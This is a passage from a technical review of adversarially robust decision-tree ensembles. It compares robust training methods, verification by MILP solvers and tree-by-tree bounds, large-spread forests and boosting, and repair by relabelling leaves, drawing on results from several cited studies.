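Vos and Verwer tested single trees of depth 4 on fourteen datasets in 2020. Average accuracy under attack was 56% for ordinary trees and 77% for GROOT, while accuracy without an attack was similar. On a sonar dataset, GROOT raised accuracy under attack from 4.9% to 43.2%, which is still worse than always predicting the more common of the two classes. The 2021 version added forests and reported better accuracy under attack than earlier methods on tabular data.

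Perturbation budgets may not be comparable across papers. On the diabetes data, GROOT kept 72.7% accuracy at ε = 0.1, while Andriushchenko and Hein's ensemble kept 64.3% at ε = 0.05, although an attacker with half the budget should do less damage. One possible reason is feature scaling. The 2020 paper doesn't state how it scaled the features, and a budget of 0.1 is tiny if blood sugar runs from 0 to 200 instead of from 0 to 1.

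Guo and colleagues compared the main methods on 18 datasets. Andriushchenko and Hein's method finished within the 12-hour limit on 15. On those 15, average accuracy under attack was 81% for PRAdaBoost, 80% for Andriushchenko and Hein's method, 79% for GROOT forests, 60% for the four-case score and 11% for ordinary AdaBoost. Guo and colleagues did not report clean accuracy, so their results don't show how much robust training reduces it.

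The low result for the four-case score probably has a lot to do with settings. Two datasets appear in both studies with the same nominal ε, and the robust errors differ greatly:

| Dataset | Training | Andriushchenko and Hein | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, ε = 0.3 | Four-case score | 13.1% | 29.7% |
| | Bound-based | 6.6% | 13.1% |
| Diabetes, ε = 0.05 | Four-case score | 40.3% | 54.4% |
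| | Bound-based | 35.7% | 37.2% |

Andriushchenko and Hein limited the trees to depth 4 and used validation data to choose how many to keep. For the four-case score, they kept eight trees on breast cancer and five on diabetes. Guo and colleagues used 100 trees for every method and did not limit the depth of the four-case trees. They did limit depth for Andriushchenko and Hein's method, but the limit is 8 in the paper's text and 4 in its list of settings.

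Their features also seem to run from −1 to 1 rather than 0 to 1, which would make the same ε half as large relative to the range. That should have lowered the errors, but they were higher, so the tuning may matter even more than the table suggests. In their 2025 benchmark, Gerlach and colleagues tuned their models for accuracy and robustness together, which avoids part of this problem.

### When lost accuracy is unavoidable

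Part of the loss in accuracy comes from the data, and no training method can remove it. For two inputs with different labels, let $r$ be the largest difference between them in any feature.

- If $r\le\varepsilon$, each input lies inside the other's box. A model that is robustly correct on one must misclassify the other, even with no attack.
- If $\varepsilon<r\le2\varepsilon$, the boxes overlap but neither contains the other input. A model can classify both correctly as they stand, but only one of them robustly.
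- If $r>2\varepsilon$, the boxes are separate, and a model can be robust on both.

Robustness conflicts with clean accuracy only for inputs within ε of each other. A larger ε reduces clean accuracy more because more pairs of inputs fall within that distance.

Vos and Verwer used the overlaps to calculate an upper limit on any model's accuracy under attack. Their method links points that have different labels and overlapping boxes, then pairs as many linked points as possible, using each point at most once. Under attack, every model misclassifies at least one point in each pair.

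In the invented dataset from the earlier sections, suppose the model has only features A and B and the budget ε is 0.1. The classes are 0.1 apart on A, so an attack can make two points with different labels identical if they share a value of B. A model must then get at least one of the two wrong under attack. At each of the two values of B, one class has three points and the other has one, which allows one such pair without reusing a point. Any model therefore makes at least two errors out of eight under attack, and the split on B makes exactly two. Because the differently labelled points in each group are within ε of each other, any model that matches this result also makes two errors on the clean data.

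Vos and Verwer also found that existing greedy methods scored close to the optimum for single trees. Much of the remaining error under attack on their datasets therefore probably came from the data rather than from greedy training.

Robust training loses little accuracy on MNIST because most pixels are almost fully black or white. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most ε = 0.3 can't move such a pixel across a threshold of 0.5, so the model can keep using the pixel by setting its threshold there. But at ε = 0.5 the attacker could turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no model could beat a constant predictor.

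On cod-rna, changing each feature by one-fortieth of its range raises the ordinary model's error from 3.4% to 41.6%, so many inputs must lie very close to the model's useful thresholds. A robust model has to give up some of the distinctions those thresholds make, or rely on features that are harder to change but less informative. Andriushchenko and Hein saw such a shift on the breast-cancer data, where their robust model used texture, area and radius much less often than the ordinary one.

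### Depth and regularisation

A robust model may need more splits to make up for the ones it can't use. On some datasets, Chen and colleagues had to grow deeper trees to get close to an ordinary model's accuracy, for example 6 levels instead of 4 for telling 2s from 6s. With 20 trees, their robust model was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one on the ten MNIST digits, and the difference shrank as they added more trees.

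Andriushchenko and Hein trained the same methods at three depths. Each cell again gives clean error and then robust error.

| Dataset | Training | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | Ordinary | 0.7%, 100% | 0.4%, 89.6% | 0.4%, 95.1% |
| | Bound-based | 1.2%, 4.8% | 0.7%, 3.8% | 0.4%, 3.0% |
| cod-rna | Ordinary | 3.9%, 37.0% | 3.4%, 41.6% | 3.2%, 49.0% |
| | Bound-based | 7.2%, 21.6% | 6.9%, 21.3% | 6.6%, 21.1% |
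| Diabetes | Ordinary | 22.7%, 44.8% | 22.7%, 55.2% | 22.1%, 83.1% |
| | Bound-based | 28.6%, 36.4% | 27.3%, 35.7% | 27.3%, 35.7% |

On the digits, robust training no longer reduces accuracy at depth 8. On cod-rna, depth barely helps, which fits the idea that the data is the main limit there. The ordinary ensembles for cod-rna and diabetes become much easier to attack as their trees get deeper, while their clean error hardly changes. Robust models don't always improve with depth either, since on breast cancer the robust error of bound-based training was 10.2% at depth 2, 6.6% at depth 4 and 8.8% at depth 8.

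Robust training sometimes improves clean accuracy. Chen and colleagues give two possible reasons, both for single trees. One is the mild regularisation described earlier. The other is that the robust score favours thresholds with few training points nearby, which also protects the tree against random noise in the data.

The evidence that robust training improves accuracy is thin. On ionosphere, a small radar dataset, a robust single tree classified 69 of 70 test inputs correctly, compared with 65 for an ordinary tree. Robust boosted ensembles classified two more test inputs correctly than ordinary ensembles on both breast cancer and diabetes, but a robust single tree on diabetes classified nine fewer correctly than an ordinary tree. When Andriushchenko and Hein gradually raised the perturbation budget used in training on three datasets, clean error rose steadily on two. On the third, which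 contains images of sandals and sneakers, it fell slightly over part of the range.

Among the ensembles of depth 4, the largest gain in clean accuracy is on the traffic-sign task of telling a speed limit of 30 from one of 70. Training with the four-case score lowered the clean error from 14.2% to 11.5%, which is about 25 fewer errors on 930 images. The ensemble trained this way had 20 trees and the ordinary one had 148, so some of the improvement may come from its smaller size.

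## Does the way an ensemble is trained change how easily it can be verified?

Robust training can cut verification from several days to a few seconds, because it makes the tree-by-tree bound almost exact. Some training methods restrict the ensemble so that the bound is always exact. But training against attacks can make verification harder. When Kantchelian and colleagues hardened their digit classifier by adversarial boosting, the MILP solver that had handled the ordinary ensemble was still running after a day.

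### How robust training tightens the bound

The tree-by-tree bound adds outputs that may require different perturbations, so it can count a safe input as an error. Andriushchenko and Hein computed both the bound and the exact robust error for the same ensembles of depth-4 trees. Each pair below lists the exact robust error first and the bound second. The remaining columns, calculated from these figures, give the share of safe inputs that the bound certifies.

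| Dataset | Ordinary training | Safe inputs certified | Bound-based training | Safe inputs certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 55.2%, 61.7% | 85% | 35.7%, 35.7% | 100% |
| cod-rna | 41.6%, 47.1% | 91% | 21.3%, 21.4% | 99.9% |
| MNIST, 1 or 5 | 90.7%, 96.0% | 43% | 1.3%, 1.4% | 99.9% |
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 89.6%, 100% | 0% | 3.8%, 4.1% | 99.7% |
| Traffic signs, speed limit 30 or 70 | 31.4%, 32.6% | 98% | 20.9%, 21.4% | 99.4% |

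When telling 2s from 6s, the ordinary ensemble is safe on about 207 of the 1,990 test images, and the bound certifies none of them. For the robust ensemble, the bound fails to certify only about six safe images. Size doesn't explain the difference, since the ordinary ensemble has 79 trees and the robust one has 88. But the bound can also work well on an ordinary ensemble, as it does for the traffic signs.

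Deeper trees loosen the bound for ordinary ensembles on some datasets. On cod-rna, the gap between the bound and the exact error grows from 2.2 percentage points at depth 2 to 12.3 at depth 8. After bound-based training there is no measurable gap at either depth.

Threshold positions probably explain much of this. In the robust digit ensemble, nearly all thresholds lie between 0.3 and 0.7, so an attacker with ε = 0.3 can rarely move a blank or fully inked pixel across one. Most trees then have few reachable leaves, and a tree's worst output is often its only possible output. In the ordinary ensemble, the thresholds lie close to 0 and 1, so the attacker can change the output of almost every tree. The worst leaves of different trees may then require contradictory changes to the input, and the bound ignores these conflicts.

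Bound-based training also avoids trees that would loosen the bound, because slack adds to the training loss. It may therefore reject a helpful tree. In the two-stump example from the section on worst-case loss, adding the second stump makes the input safe but raises the training loss from 2.7 to 7.4.

The bound can become tight even when it is not the training objective. Andriushchenko and Hein trained boosted stumps on the exact worst-case loss, and the bound came within 0.1 percentage points of the exact robust error on seven of eight datasets. On the eighth, Fashion-MNIST, the exact error was 10.8% and the bound was 11.5%. Stumps trained on the bound had 11.8% for both. Robust training in general therefore seems to remove most of the gap between the bound and the exact error. Training on the bound removes the rest, but on Fashion-MNIST it also raised the exact error by one percentage point.

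### From days to seconds

A tight bound matters because it is so much faster to compute. Andriushchenko and Hein timed both methods on full test sets, using their robust ensembles:

| Dataset | Test inputs | MILP | Bound | Exact error, then bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cod-rna | 271,617 | 31.9 minutes | 3.5 s | 21.3%, 21.4% |
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 1,990 | 2.6 minutes | 0.10 s | 3.8%, 4.1% |
| MNIST, ten digits | 10,000 | 5.5 days | 4.6 s | 12.5%, 15.8% |
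| Fashion-MNIST, ten classes | 10,000 | 3.3 days | 4.2 s | 23.2%, 25.9% |

For the ten digits, the MILP takes about 48 seconds per image and the bound takes about half a millisecond. The MILP times are for the yes-or-no version of the problem, which was about 100 times faster on average than searching for the smallest perturbation.

The bound is looser with ten classes. On MNIST, it fails to certify about 330 safe images. One likely reason is that training fits each digit's ensemble separately, while each check compares two ensembles. These trees also grow up to 30 levels deep.

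The owner can get the exact figure faster by running the bound first and sending only the undecided images to the solver. The bound leaves 1,580 images uncertified, but the model misclassifies about 270 of those without an attack, so only about 1,310 need the solver. At 48 seconds each, they would take about 17 hours instead of 5.5 days. The run would probably take longer than that, because the images that the bound can't certify are likely to be the slow ones. An attack could first find many of the roughly 980 vulnerable images, so that the solver can skip them.

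Fast verification also helps during training. Andriushchenko and Hein used robust error on validation data to decide how many trees to keep. They used the bound for their own ensembles and the MILP for the four-case ensembles. Because the MILP was slow, they tried fewer tree counts for the four-case ensembles, which may therefore have been slightly less well tuned.

### Eight training methods and one exact solver

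Gerlach and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, as far as they knew, nobody had thoroughly studied how the training method affects verification time. They trained eight kinds of ensemble on six datasets and verified all of them with the same MILP formulation and the same open-source solver, SCIP.

Three of the eight kinds of ensemble were boosted, with ordinary, four-case and bound-based training respectively. The other five were random forests: an ordinary one, GROOT, a forest with the four-case score, Treant, and a baseline trained on data with random noise. The smallest dataset had 178 wines, and the largest were samples of up to 10,000 records on census income (Adult), malware and payment fraud.

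Gerlach and colleagues tuned each method, including its training budget, jointly for clean and adversarial accuracy. They ran the solver on a small validation sample for every candidate model. Training, tuning and verification could take up to 48 hours per method and dataset on a single processor core. Treant ran out of time on the three larger datasets, and the noise baseline has no results on those datasets either.

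The table gives median accuracy and then median adversarial accuracy over seven runs.

| Method | Wine | Ionosphere | German Credit | Malware | Fraud | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted, ordinary | 0.93, 0.84 | 0.85, 0.80 | 0.69, 0.66 | 0.56, 0.45 | 0.76, 0.03 | 0.81, 0.81 |
| Boosted, four-case | 0.95, 0.87 | 0.91, 0.80 | 0.73, 0.70 | 0.59, 0.46 | 0.74, 0.41 | 0.85, 0.85 |
| Boosted, bound-based | 0.94, 0.83 | 0.92, 0.90 | 0.73, 0.72 | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.78, 0.78 | 0.85, 0.85 |
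| Forest, ordinary | 0.97, 0.86 | 0.92, 0.83 | 0.73, 0.70 | 0.58, 0.41 | 0.77, 0.10 | 0.85, 0.84 |
| Forest, GROOT | 0.97, 0.86 | 0.94, 0.92 | 0.70, 0.69 | 0.59, 0.58 | 0.77, 0.76 | 0.85, 0.84 |
| Forest, four-case | 0.95, 0.88 | 0.94, 0.88 | 0.74, 0.71 | 0.60, 0.57 | 0.76, 0.73 | 0.85, 0.85 |
| Forest, Treant | 0.91, 0.77 | 0.91, 0.88 | 0.69, 0.66 | – | – | – |
| Forest, noisy data | 0.98, 0.84 | 0.92, 0.88 | 0.78, 0.50 | – | – | – |

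Bound-based boosting and GROOT were the most robust overall. The four-case score worked well in forests but not reliably in boosting. On the malware and ionosphere data, boosted ensembles trained with it were about as vulnerable as ordinarily trained ones, and on the fraud data it reached only 0.41. Gerlach and colleagues couldn't explain this. A badly chosen training budget probably isn't the cause, since they tuned it.

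On Wine, German Credit and Adult, the ordinary forest, when tuned for robustness, did about as well as the robust forests, partly because the verification budgets were small.

Verification times differed much more than accuracies. They ranged from 0.1 to 1,000 seconds, depending mainly on the dataset. Within a dataset, the slowest kind of ensemble took about 100 times as long to verify as the fastest.

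| Method | Training time | Verification time |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted, ordinary | 0.1–2.2 s | among the shortest |
| Boosted, four-case | 0.2–14 s | among the shortest |
| Boosted, bound-based | 11–2,823 s | longest of the boosted ensembles, but often shorter than most forests, by up to 10 times |
| Forest, Treant | 539–2,905 s | similar to bound-based boosting |
| Forest, ordinary | 0.04–0.6 s | about 10 times ordinary boosting |
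| Forest, GROOT | 0.4–3.2 s | about 10 times ordinary boosting |
| Forest, four-case | 0.2–4.1 s | about 10 times ordinary boosting |
| Forest, noisy data | 0.1–1.7 s | varies widely, often longer than other forests |

The exact solver's verification time depended more on whether the ensemble was boosted than on whether it was trained robustly. Ordinary, GROOT and four-case forests took about the same time to verify, although their adversarial accuracies on the fraud data were 0.10, 0.76 and 0.73. Among the boosted ensembles, the most robust kind was the slowest to verify.

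GROOT and four-case forests took 10 to 100 times as long to verify as to train. Bound-based boosting took about ten times as long to train as to verify, but its training was so slow that its total time was usually still longer. On the fraud data, these ratios suggest a total of about 50 minutes for bound-based boosting and between half a minute and four minutes for GROOT. On the small ionosphere dataset, they suggest about 40 seconds for bound-based boosting and between 6 and 54 seconds for GROOT, so either could be faster.

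The paper's conclusion suggests that there may be a trade-off between fast training and fast verification, though Gerlach and colleagues see no reason for one and found no correlation between training and verification times. Ordinary boosting is evidence against a general trade-off, because it trains quickly and produces ensembles that are quick to verify.

### Why boosted ensembles were faster to verify

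The results don't show that boosting itself makes an ensemble easy to verify. The ensembles differed in size because the depth and number of trees were tuned separately for each method. Verification time rises steeply with both, so fewer or shallower trees could by themselves make verification ten times faster.

Gerlach and colleagues leave open how much of the difference comes from size. They believe that size can't explain all of it, and that how splits are chosen also makes the solver's problem easier or harder. Testing this would require ensembles with the same number of trees and leaves. It is also unclear whether the tuned ensembles for the bound-based method were stumps, since the paper introduces the method as boosted decision *stumps*. If they were, the MILP wasn't needed, because a fast exact algorithm exists for stump ensembles.

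Less robust models may also be quicker to verify. A solver can stop once it finds one harmful perturbation, but to prove an input safe it has to rule out all of them. On the fraud data, the ordinary boosted ensemble classifies 76% of inputs correctly, but only 3% under attack, so its short verification time may mean that the solver found attacks easily. The four-case boosted ensembles were also fast to verify and often not very robust.

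Using one exact solver throughout makes the comparison fair, but it hides the main advantage of bound-based training. Andriushchenko and Hein's results suggest that, for ensembles trained this way, the bound would have settled nearly all inputs in a fraction of a second. Gerlach and colleagues recommend approximate verification, or checking fewer inputs, to speed up tuning, but their preliminary trial of one heuristic verifier gave inconsistent results.

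### When accuracy is the same with and without an attack

Bound-based boosting has identical clean and adversarial accuracy on malware (0.60), fraud (0.78) and Adult (0.85). Either the model is robust on practically every input it classifies correctly, or it gives nearly all inputs the same answer. A constant predictor would also have identical scores, and a solver would verify it almost instantly.

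Gerlach and colleagues knew of this danger and had hoped to prevent it by tuning for both kinds of accuracy. Because the results varied widely between runs, they suspect that some of the ordinary boosted ensembles on the fraud data mostly predicted the majority class. The medians don't support this for the typical run, since a model that always predicts the majority class could not have an adversarial accuracy of 0.03.

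For the bound-based ensembles, the answer depends on how common the larger class is. Gerlach and colleagues sampled the large datasets to make the classes more even, but the paper doesn't give the resulting shares. With two classes, always predicting the larger one is right at least half the time, so the malware model beats that baseline by at most 10 percentage points and the fraud model by at most 28. If 78% of the fraud sample belonged to one class, none of the six methods with results on that dataset would have beaten the baseline, with or without an attack.

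The Adult results show that identical scores can have a harmless explanation. Even the ordinary forest drops only from 0.85 to 0.84 on that data, because the budget of 0.0033 is too small to change many predictions. The fraud data has an even smaller budget, 0.00015, yet it breaks the ordinary models. A robust model could avoid this without becoming constant by relying on features with widely spaced values, such as encoded categories, which a budget that small can't change.

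The malware result is the more doubtful of the two because 0.60 is so close to what guessing would achieve. To settle the question, one would need to know what share of the rarer class each model detects.

### Forests whose trees cannot interfere

*Verifiable learning* trains ensembles to be easy to verify, rather than relying on robust training to make verification easier. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* applied the idea in 2023 to forests in which each tree casts one vote. The rule described earlier, that different trees' thresholds on the same feature must be more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, is called the large-spread condition. Thresholds within the same tree can be arbitrarily close.

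The paper explains the condition with three trees that split the same feature at 10, 12 and 17. Suppose the feature's value is 11, all three trees vote correctly, and the attacker can change the value by up to 2. Lowering it to 10 flips the first tree's vote, and raising it above 12 flips the second's. The attacker can't do both, so two correct votes always remain. A verifier that checked each tree separately would find two vulnerable trees out of three and wrongly conclude that the forest was vulnerable.

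The thresholds 12 and 17 cannot cause this problem. The attacker controls a range of width 4, and the two thresholds are 5 apart, so no input can be close enough to both. In a large-spread forest, thresholds on the same feature in different trees are always too far apart in this way, so successful attacks on different trees always change different features. The attacker can combine them without one undoing another.

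Verification then takes three steps:

1. For each tree, find the smallest perturbation that makes it vote for the wrong class.
2. If the attacker can flip only a minority of the trees, the input is safe.
3. Otherwise, take the cheapest attacks that together flip a majority, and check whether their combined size is within the budget.

The combined size is the largest of the individual sizes under the ℓ∞ norm and their sum under the ℓ1 norm. For $m$ trees with $N$ nodes in total, the check takes time proportional to $N+m\log m$, and it is exact for every $\ell_p$ norm. It works because all votes count equally, so the attacker can do no better than flip the trees that need the smallest perturbations.

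Training such a forest is harder. Selecting a subset of a given size that satisfies the condition from many ordinary trees is NP-hard. This approach also failed on the paper's datasets, where any two trees of an ordinary forest broke the condition because they used the same important features with nearly the same thresholds.

The 2023 algorithm therefore changes the trees. It trains several times as many trees as it needs, starts with a random one, and repeatedly adds the tree that conflicts with the chosen ones on the fewest features. It then pushes conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts until no conflicts remain, and discards the tree if some still remain after a fixed number of attempts. For large forests, it can also divide the features into groups and build a smaller forest on each group, since trees with no features in common can't conflict.

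### Boosted ensembles with the same restriction

Calzavara and colleagues extended the method to boosting in 2024. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the restriction makes the tree-by-tree sum exact, so exact verification takes time proportional to the number of nodes.

Under other norms, verification stays NP-hard even with the restriction. Boosted trees contribute different amounts to the sum, so the attacker has to weigh how much perturbation it takes to change each tree's output against how much that change affects the sum.

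The proof turns this into the subset-sum problem, the problem of deciding whether some of a given set of whole numbers add up to a target. For the numbers 3, 5 and 6, for example, it builds one stump per number, each on a different feature. The stump for 3 outputs 3 if its feature is above 3 and 0 otherwise, and the others work the same way. Every feature starts at 0.25, and the ensemble predicts the positive class if the stumps' outputs add up to at least the target. The attacker's ℓ1 budget also equals the target.

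With a target of 8, the attack works because crossing the thresholds at 3 and 5 takes a perturbation of just over 7.5 and gives a sum of 8. With a target of 7, no attack works, because crossing the threshold at 6 alone gives too small a sum and crossing any two thresholds takes a perturbation of more than 7. The attacker succeeds exactly when some of the numbers add up to the target. The large-spread condition holds because the stumps all use different features, but it doesn't make verification easier.

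Calzavara and colleagues solve these cases by dividing the budget into units, much as Wang and colleagues do for stumps, but they work tree by tree rather than feature by feature. This is fast if the attacker can change only a few features. For the ℓ1 norm, finer units give a more precise answer but increase the running time.

Their training method is also simpler than the one for forests. They modified LightGBM, another boosting program, to record every threshold it uses. A later tree can't split a feature within $2\varepsilon$ of a threshold that an earlier tree used on the same feature. Training stops early if no usable thresholds are left.

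### What the restriction costs

The table compares ordinary and large-spread models at the largest ℓ∞ budget in each study, with the ordinary model first in each pair. The forests have 101 trees of depth up to 6. Where the verifier for ordinary models ran out of time on some inputs, the table gives a range for accuracy under attack.

| Model | Dataset | ε | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
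|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | Fashion-MNIST, T-shirt or dress | 0.015 | 0.96, 0.92 | 0.50–0.52, 0.89 |
| Forest | MNIST, 2 or 6 | 0.015 | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.62–0.72, 0.94 |
| Forest | Malware (REWEMA) | 0.015 | 0.98, 0.88 | 0.78, 0.88 |
| Forest | Web spam | 0.0006 | 0.94, 0.85 | 0.81, 0.82 |
| Boosted | Fashion-MNIST, T-shirt or dress | 0.015 | 0.97, 0.97 | 0.47–0.89, 0.88 |
| Boosted | MNIST, 2 or 6 | 0.03 | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.75–0.95, 0.97 |
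| Boosted | Web spam | 0.0008 | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.61–0.97, 0.96 |

The large-spread forests lose a lot of accuracy on the two security datasets. On the malware data, the large-spread forest scores 0.88, the same as an ordinary forest of 25 trees with depth 4. On web spam, it scores below the small forest's 0.90. In both cases, the restriction removes all the accuracy gained from the larger size.

Boosted ensembles lose no measurable accuracy under the ℓ∞ norm, and at most three percentage points (on web spam) when trained for the ℓ0 or ℓ1 norm. Calzavara and colleagues suggest that later trees make up for the limits placed on earlier ones. The training method probably helps too, because LightGBM takes the forbidden thresholds into account when it fits the leaves, whereas the forest algorithm moves thresholds after the trees are finished.

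The restriction can make an ensemble more robust as a side effect, but this isn't guaranteed. On Fashion-MNIST with an ℓ1 budget of 0.15, accuracy under attack fell from 0.72 to 0.66. The gains are also much smaller than those from robust training. On the task of telling 2s from 6s, the large-spread boosted ensemble keeps 97% accuracy at ε = 0.03, whereas Andriushchenko and Hein's bound-trained ensemble keeps 96.2% at ten times that budget.

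The gain in verification speed is clearer. On the MNIST test set, the verifier for large-spread forests took 129 seconds and used 0.03 GB of memory. SILVA, an exact verifier for ordinary ensembles, took about four hours and used 64 GB on an ordinary forest of the same size, and it returned no result for 190 images.

For boosting, Calzavara and colleagues trained ordinary ensembles with the same number of trees and nodes as the large-spread ones, which removes the effect of size that clouds the 2025 study. They verified 500 test inputs for each:

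| Dataset | Attacker's limit | Ordinary ensemble | Large-spread ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.015 | 3,448 s | 4 s |
| Web spam | ℓ∞, 0.0008 | 2,142 s | 4 s |
| Web spam | ℓ0, 3 features | 902 s | 2 s |
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | ℓ∞, 0.01 | 1 s | 13 s |
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | ℓ∞, 0.03 | 3 s | 3 s |

On MNIST under the ℓ∞ norm, the ordinary ensemble was as fast to verify as the restricted one or faster, and Calzavara and colleagues have no clear explanation. Under the other norms, the ordinary ensemble was slower on MNIST too, taking 23 seconds compared with 1 for ℓ0, and 42 to 157 seconds compared with 3 to 8 for ℓ1. Ordinary ensembles can evidently differ enormously in how hard they are to verify. With the restriction, the owner knows before training that verification will be fast.

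### Large budgets and few features

The large-spread condition becomes much stricter as the perturbation budget ε grows. On a feature scaled from 0 to 1, thresholds in different trees must be more than 0.06 apart at ε = 0.03, so up to 17 trees can use the feature. The limit falls to five trees at ε = 0.1 and two at ε = 0.3, the usual budget in robust training on MNIST.

Images have hundreds of pixels to divide among the trees, but many tabular datasets have few features. The diabetes dataset, for example, has eight. At ε = 0.05, at most ten trees can use each feature, so the ensemble can have at most 80 trees, even if every tree is a stump. Deeper trees use several features each, which would lower the limit. Both studies used datasets with at least 254 features and small budgets, so their accuracy figures may not carry over to data like these.

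The owner also has to choose the perturbation budget before training. The fast check remains exact for any smaller ℓ∞ budget, but for a larger one, thresholds in different trees may be too close together, and the tree-by-tree sum is again only a bound.

Calzavara and colleagues proposed combining their large-spread restriction with robust training but did not test the combination. Training on the tree-by-tree bound would suit this restriction, because the bound equals the true lowest margin on a large-spread ensemble. Such training would therefore minimise the exact worst-case loss, which Andriushchenko and Hein could do only for stumps.

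## Can a model that fails verification be repaired without retraining it from scratch?

An ensemble that fails verification doesn't always need retraining from scratch. Relabeling its leaves can make it harder to attack, but provides no proof for a boosted ensemble. A training loop that includes a verifier does provide a proof, though not of low robust error, and can take days. Screening inputs at run time stops some attacks but doesn't make the model itself more robust.

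### Changing the leaf labels

Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Decision Tree Relabeling*, keep every split of a finished tree and choose new labels for its leaves. As with their optimal trees, a training point counts as correct only if no leaf within the attacker's reach has the wrong label. If $R_i$ is the set of leaves that point $i$ can reach, the task is to choose leaf labels $c_t$ that maximise

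$$\sum_i \mathbb 1\big[c_t=y_i\ \text{for every leaf } t\in R_i\big].$$

A tree of depth 5 can have 32 leaves and so about four billion labellings. The algorithm avoids trying them all by looking for conflicts:

1. List the leaves that each training point can reach.
2. Link every two points that have different labels and a reachable leaf in common. No labelling can get both right.
3. Find the smallest set of points that touches every link, and set those points aside.
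4. Give each leaf the label of the remaining points that can reach it. These points all agree, because no links are left.

Step 3 is a minimum vertex cover problem, which is hard for graphs in general. Here every link joins a point of one class to a point of the other, so a matching algorithm can solve it in time proportional to $n^{2.5}$ for $n$ points. Vos and Verwer used the same calculation to find their upper limit on any model's accuracy under attack, except that they treated two points as conflicting if their boxes overlapped.

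With $m$ features and $\ell$ leaves, the whole procedure takes at most $O(nm\ell+n^2\ell+n^{2.5})$ steps. It took seconds for single trees on samples of a wine-quality dataset and longer for ensembles. The $n^2$ term could be a problem on large datasets, since 60,000 points split equally between two classes form 900 million pairs with one point from each class.

Relabelling can't move a threshold. In the invented dataset from the earlier sections, ordinary training splits on feature A, and at $\varepsilon=0.1$ an attacker can move any of the eight points into either leaf. The best new labelling gives both leaves the same label, which reduces the errors under attack from eight to four. A tree that split on B instead would make only two. If the tree also split on B below A, relabelling could give the leaves labels that depend only on B, which would reduce the errors to two as well, but ordinary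 training stops after A because both children are already pure.

### Relabelling a whole ensemble

The proof of optimality applies only to a single classification tree. Vos and Verwer also relabelled random forests and boosted ensembles of up to 100 trees, where the best labels for each tree separately may not be the best for the trees' combined output. This problem is worse for boosted ensembles because their leaves hold numbers instead of classes.

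The results were still good on most of the ten datasets. The table gives accuracy before and after relabelling, with accuracy under attack computed by a MILP solver. The perturbation budget is 0.05, except for diabetes (0.01) and wine (0.025).

| Dataset | Share of larger class | Boosted, no attack | Boosted, under attack | GROOT forest, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (diagnostic) | 63% | 91.7%, 93.1% | 60.6%, 82.1% | 80.5%, 84.7% |
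| Ionosphere | 64% | 90.6%, 86.3% | 63.5%, 81.5% | 90.3%, 91.2% |
| Diabetes | 65% | 74.2%, 71.9% | 59.6%, 69.7% | 70.3%, 73.0% |
| Biodegradation | 66% | 87.2%, 66.3% | 7.8%, 66.3% | 64.8%, 78.1% |
| Wine quality | 63% | 77.4%, 49.4% | 20.2%, 49.4% | 38.4%, 60.6% |

Averaged over ten datasets, relabelling raised the boosted ensembles' accuracy under attack from 56% to 75%, about the same as GROOT forests trained robustly from the start (74%). Relabelled GROOT forests did best, at 80%. The comparison doesn't include boosted ensembles trained on a proven bound.

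On the biodegradation dataset, relabelling raises accuracy under attack from 7.8% to 66.3%, but the relabelled ensemble also scores 66.3% without an attack, the same as a constant predictor. On wine, it scores lower than a constant predictor. When most trees rely on fragile splits, relabelling probably gives all the leaves of a tree the same label, as it did for feature A, and the ensemble stops distinguishing the classes. These two datasets account for most of the lost clean accuracy. The average loss on the other eight is about one percentage point.

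Vos and Verwer also tested adversarial pruning, an older method that removes conflicting points from the training data and then trains as usual. Boosted ensembles trained this way averaged only 57% accuracy under attack, because the training algorithm can still place thresholds too close to the remaining points.

Relabelling the leaves of a single tree cannot raise its robust error on the training data, because the old labels were among the candidates. This guarantee doesn't extend to ensembles or new inputs, so the owner has to verify the model again. Some of the earlier verification work can be reused because the splits haven't moved, so each test input can still reach the same leaves and only the leaf values have changed.

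An owner who tries several repairs can also save time by searching for attacks before attempting a proof. Cascioli and colleagues' restricted search used 19% of the features on average and missed 6.4% of the attacks that a full search would find. This is accurate enough to reject poor repairs quickly, so only the final candidate needs the full check.

A version that adjusts leaf values instead of labels would suit boosting better. With all the splits fixed, the worst-case loss is convex in the leaf values of the whole ensemble, by the same argument that Andriushchenko and Hein used for one new tree. The difficulty is that a verifier would have to find the worst perturbation for every training point each time the values change.

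### Putting the verifier inside training

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, built a training loop of this kind, in which each violation that a verifier finds becomes a constraint on the leaf values. (This is the Chen of the cost-aware intervals, not of the four-case score.) They aim at properties that hold for every possible input, because attackers in security applications can choose inputs unlike any in the test set:

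- **Monotonicity:** raising a chosen feature never lowers the score (or never raises it).
- **Stability:** changing one chosen feature by any amount changes the score by at most $c$.
- **High confidence:** if the model considers an input malicious with a probability of at least 98%, changing one cheap feature cannot make it look benign.
- **Redundancy:** to disguise such an input, the attacker has to change cheap features from at least two groups.
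- **Small neighbourhood:** changing every feature by up to $\varepsilon$ standard deviations changes the score by at most $c\varepsilon$.

None of these requires every input to keep its class, which only a constant predictor could achieve. The last property is closest to the robustness discussed so far, but it protects only inputs whose score is more than $c\varepsilon$ from zero. Chen and colleagues set this limit at 5 for Twitter spam accounts, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 99.3%, and at 15 for spam links. A model can satisfy the property and still have a high robust error.

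The loop has five steps:

1. XGBoost adds a tree. Each of its leaves becomes a rule that adds a value to the score if certain conditions hold.
2. An integer program with two copies of the ensemble searches for a pair of inputs that violates a property.
3. The pair becomes a linear constraint on the values of the rules that apply to the two inputs. Earlier constraints stay in force.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the rules' values and thresholds on the training data, subject to all the constraints.
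5. The verifier checks the model again. Once it finds no violation, the loop adds the next tree.

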